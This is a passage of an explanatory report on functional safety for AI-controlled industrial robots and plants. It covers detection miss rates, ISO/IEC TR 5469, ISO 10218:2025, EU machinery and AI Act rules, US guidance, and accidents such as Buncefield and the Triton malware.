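The calculation assumes that the system detects every person. A light curtain nearly meets this assumption for anyone who crosses it, because any solid body blocks the beam. A camera with a learned model can distinguish a person from a pallet, which avoids needless stops, but it can also fail to recognise someone.

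If people enter a robot's area ten times an hour and only the camera can stop the robot, a model that misses one person in 1,000 would miss someone every 100 hours on average. Level d allows the protective function to fail no more than once in a million hours, so the model would fail 10,000 times too often.

The camera takes many images of each person, which gives the model several chances to detect them. If the model missed a person in one image out of ten, and the misses were independent, it would miss them in seven images in a row only once in 10 million times. But someone crouching in dark clothes behind a box may be equally hard to recognise in every image. Waiting for seven images also takes 0.35 seconds at 20 images a second, which adds about 90 centimetres to the separation distance.

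A performance level does not cover detection errors, because a camera can miss a crouching person even when none of its components is faulty. A supplier could truthfully give a level for the electronics without having measured how often the model misses people, so buyers need both the performance level and the miss rate.

#### TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC considers three ways of combining AI with functional safety: using AI inside a protective function, using a conventional function to protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design protective functions. Most current practice is of the second kind.

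TR 5469 also sorts AI into usage levels and into classes based on how well engineers can check it, as *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains. The six usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where designers have separated the two sufficiently so the AI has no effect on the protective function. Existing methods are enough to develop and review Class I technology, only partly enough for Class II, and inadequate for Class III.

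In the hydrogen system, a learned model predicts how leaking gas will spread through an enclosed space and shows the result to operators. The designers placed the model at level D of this scheme because a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently of it, and they added a non-AI backup for the model. They could then let the model keep learning during operation. If the model had decided when to shut down the plant, every update could have changed a protective function.

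ISO/IEC lists several obstacles to validating AI inside a protective function. Nobody can write a full specification in advance, such as one that describes every way a person might look to a camera. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and performance can drift as conditions change. The measures ISO/IEC proposes include tests in simulation and on real equipment, monitoring after installation, different models that check each other, and a form of runtime assurance in which a supervision function keeps the system within safe limits.

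The technical report describes such measures but does not require anyone to use them. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, says that Part 1 will cover methods, processes and system designs for the same three combinations, alongside the existing functional safety standards. According to ISO/IEC, a committee vote on the draft of Part 3, a collection of examples, closed on 11 April 2026. The finished specification would not supply the missing data on how often a given detector misses people.

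An AI model's mistakes are much more dangerous if it can override a robot's safeguards than if it can only add to them. For example, a camera model might slow the robot early when it recognises a person. If it misses someone, a certified laser scanner still stops the robot at the minimum distance. But if the model can switch off the scanner when it classifies an approaching object as a pallet, it has become part of the protective function, because mistaking a person for a pallet could lead to an injury.

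### New standards for robots

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 its use in a particular workplace. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by the standards expert Matthias Umbreit, explains that the 2011 edition generally required level d for every safety-related control function. The new edition gives each function its own default:

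| Function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Stops dangerous movement when a protective device detects someone | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 0.25 metres per second | d |
| Emergency stop | Stops all dangerous movement when a person presses the button | c |

Designers can depart from a default if they do a more detailed risk assessment. The emergency stop probably has a lower default because it is a backup. It also depends on someone noticing the danger and reaching the button in time. Very weak robots are now a separate class and usually need only level b.

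The new edition also includes limits on force and pressure for robots that may touch people. It treats clamping separately from contact that pushes a body part aside, because a clamped hand cannot move away. The potential for harm also depends on what the gripper holds. In ISO's example, a small, hot metal bolt is harmful, while a large box of paper tissues is not. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because a manufacturer can validate only a particular application as collaborative.

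This approach is hard to reconcile with general-purpose robot models. A robot that accepts written instructions could use the same software to move tissues in the morning and hot bolts in the afternoon. The company would have to assess both jobs and prevent the robot from accepting any others. None of the main changes that ISO lists for the 2025 edition concerns machine learning.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) made both parts harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. If a manufacturer follows them, its robot is now legally presumed to meet the EU requirements they cover. But the decision applies to the old machinery directive, whose list of standards expires on 20 January 2027. The presumption will therefore last four and a half months unless the European Commission also lists the standards under the new regulation.

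Mobile robots need different rules because the dangerous area moves with them. The US standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, was completed in October 2026. Its earlier parts are for manufacturers and installers, and the last is for the companies that use the robots. Users need rules too because they can create a danger without touching the robot, for example by stacking pallets at a corner so that its scanner can no longer detect people in time. Driverless mine trucks have a separate international standard, ISO 17757.

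A humanoid robot has to balance, so it may fall on someone when its power goes off. ISO has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. For now, the simplest protection is to keep people out of the area the robot could fall into.

### European and US law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to have a control system that keeps them within their defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover the foreseeable ways the machine's behaviour will evolve.

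Software-based safety systems in these machines must record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. Manufacturers must also enable a log of safety software versions that is kept for five years after each upload. These records could supply much of the information missing from the accident records, but the regulation allows them to be used only to show compliance when an authority asks.

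An outside body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour, whereas the maker of an ordinary light curtain can avoid outside assessment by fully applying the relevant harmonised standards. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that a person detector whose parameters never change after training may still count as self-evolving if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells certification services and would gain from a broad definition, but a narrow one would let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by freezing a model whose errors nobody had measured.

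#### The amended AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own requirements for high-risk AI. *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explains that AI in a product counts as high-risk if it is relevant to safety and the law requires an outside assessment. A manufacturer of a person detector based on machine learning could therefore have faced two sets of rules for the same component.

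The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removed most of that overlap. It exempts machinery from the AI Act's detailed high-risk requirements and requires the Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. Under the text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2026), they must apply by 2 August 2028.

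Manufacturers will have the Machinery Regulation's general rules but no detailed rules for AI from January 2027 until those requirements apply, which could be more than 18 months. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

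The amendment also clarifies that AI that only improves performance, convenience or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model controlling a picking arm behind a fence would probably fall outside the definition, but the same model could fall within it if the arm operated beside a worker. An independent limit such as a fence may therefore reduce a manufacturer's legal duties as well as the danger.

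#### US rules and guidance for plants

US workplace law has no equivalent. National Law Review reports that OSHA has issued no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes. Employers still have a general duty to keep workplaces safe, and the ordinary rules on machine guards and locking off power apply to AI-controlled machines. An AI camera may supplement a legally required guard but cannot replace it. These rules address the most common fatal situation, maintenance inside the guarded area, whatever software the robot uses, but they do not require anyone to show how often a learned controller is wrong.

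The guidance that CISA and its foreign partners published in December 2025 for process plants and other infrastructure is voluntary. It opposes using language models for safety decisions, and it advises operators to decide first whether they need AI and to keep a person responsible for its use. It also favours sending data out of the control network over giving an AI system a permanent connection into it. A connection that carries only outgoing data protects the plant from a faulty model or an attacker, but it rules out direct AI control of the kind that ENEOS uses.

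### Evidence that the practices work

Accident records suggest that the average robot has become safer, but they lack injury rates, so researchers cannot use them to determine how much guards and safer designs contributed. Researchers also cannot remove the guards from half of a factory's robots to measure the difference. The evidence for any single practice is therefore mostly indirect.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 accidents involving control systems and traced 44% mainly to poor specification and another 21% to changes made after the equipment entered service. The sample is small and predates modern AI, but it suggests that most of the danger comes from causes other than the random faults that performance levels measure. Learned models could worsen both problems, because they are hard to specify and their suppliers update them often.

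The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 shows how an independent limit can fail when nobody makes sure that it still works. A gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a storage tank, so the control room did not know that the level was still rising. A switch independent of the gauge could have stopped the flow, but staff had left it inoperable after a test because they did not understand that it needed a padlock to hold a lever in place. The tank overflowed, and the explosion injured 43 people.

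People also disable protective devices deliberately. A 2006 report by Germany's accident insurers estimated that metalworkers bypassed about 37% of these devices, permanently or some of the time. Workers have a motive to bypass a device when it often stops the machine unnecessarily, or when a learned controller often needs human intervention.

An attacker can also defeat protection that is independent of the AI. In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers had separated the safety system from the process controls, but the attackers could reach it through the plant's network. An error in the attack appears to have triggered a shutdown, which led to the malware's discovery.

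### Stops, updates and lost production

An emergency stop is useful only if stopping makes the situation safer. The Machinery Regulation does not require one on machines where it would not reduce the risk, and requires that emergency stops on all other machines create no additional risks. For example, a robot arm that stops while pouring molten metal may leave the metal flowing. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that engineers define an approved way to end each action, then interrupt the robot at random moments and compare its behaviour with the plan. ISO 10218 now also requires a separate normal stop, partly so that workers do not use the emergency stop for routine purposes such as shutting down at the end of a shift.

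An update can invalidate a safety assessment without changing any protective device. In the separation example, suppose the company fixed the minimum distance at 1.3 metres, and a new model then has the robot lift heavier boxes. The extra weight means the arm takes 0.6 seconds and 0.3 metres to stop, which raises the required distance to 1.72 metres. Every sensor still works as before, but the fixed distance is 42 centimetres too short. A load limit would prevent this only if the robot could measure the weight and refuse to lift the box.

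EU law might not treat a model update as a substantial modification, which can make whoever carries it out responsible for a new assessment. To qualify, a change must be one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Monthly model updates that the manufacturer planned from the start would fall outside the definition, although the original risk assessment should have covered them.

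The rules also cover production much less than people's safety. The Machinery Regulation aims to protect health and safety, and it extends to property only "where appropriate". A water company could stop its pumps safely after an AI error and still leave a town without water. Plants can set their own failure targets for spoiled batches or lost supply and apply the same methods to them, but companies generally have more freedom to decide how much of that loss to accept.

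### The cost and delay of safety rules

Machine builders object that safety rules are expensive and slow. European manufacturers, including Germany's machinery association VDMA, argued that the AI Act would make them prove the same thing twice, and EU lawmakers largely agreed. When the Council of the European Union postponed the Act's high-risk rules, it also cited late standards and the risk of sharply higher costs. Part 2 of ISO 10218 now runs to more than 250 pages, which Umbreit expects to make designers' work harder. Work on the revised standard began before vision-language-action models existed. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

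The complaint about duplicate assessments is reasonable, because a second certificate for the same component adds cost without necessarily adding evidence. The complaint about delay is harder to accept when a learned model is a person's only protection, because the time is spent measuring how often the model fails to detect people. A company that skips this step exposes its workers to a risk it has not measured.

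For other uses of AI, designers can avoid much of the delay by keeping the model outside the protective function. If an external assessment takes three months and the supplier releases a new model every month, a model inside the protective function will always be about three versions out of date. Designers can update a model outside it every month without changing the assessed equipment, provided that someone checks each release against the speed, load and stopping distance the assessment relied on.
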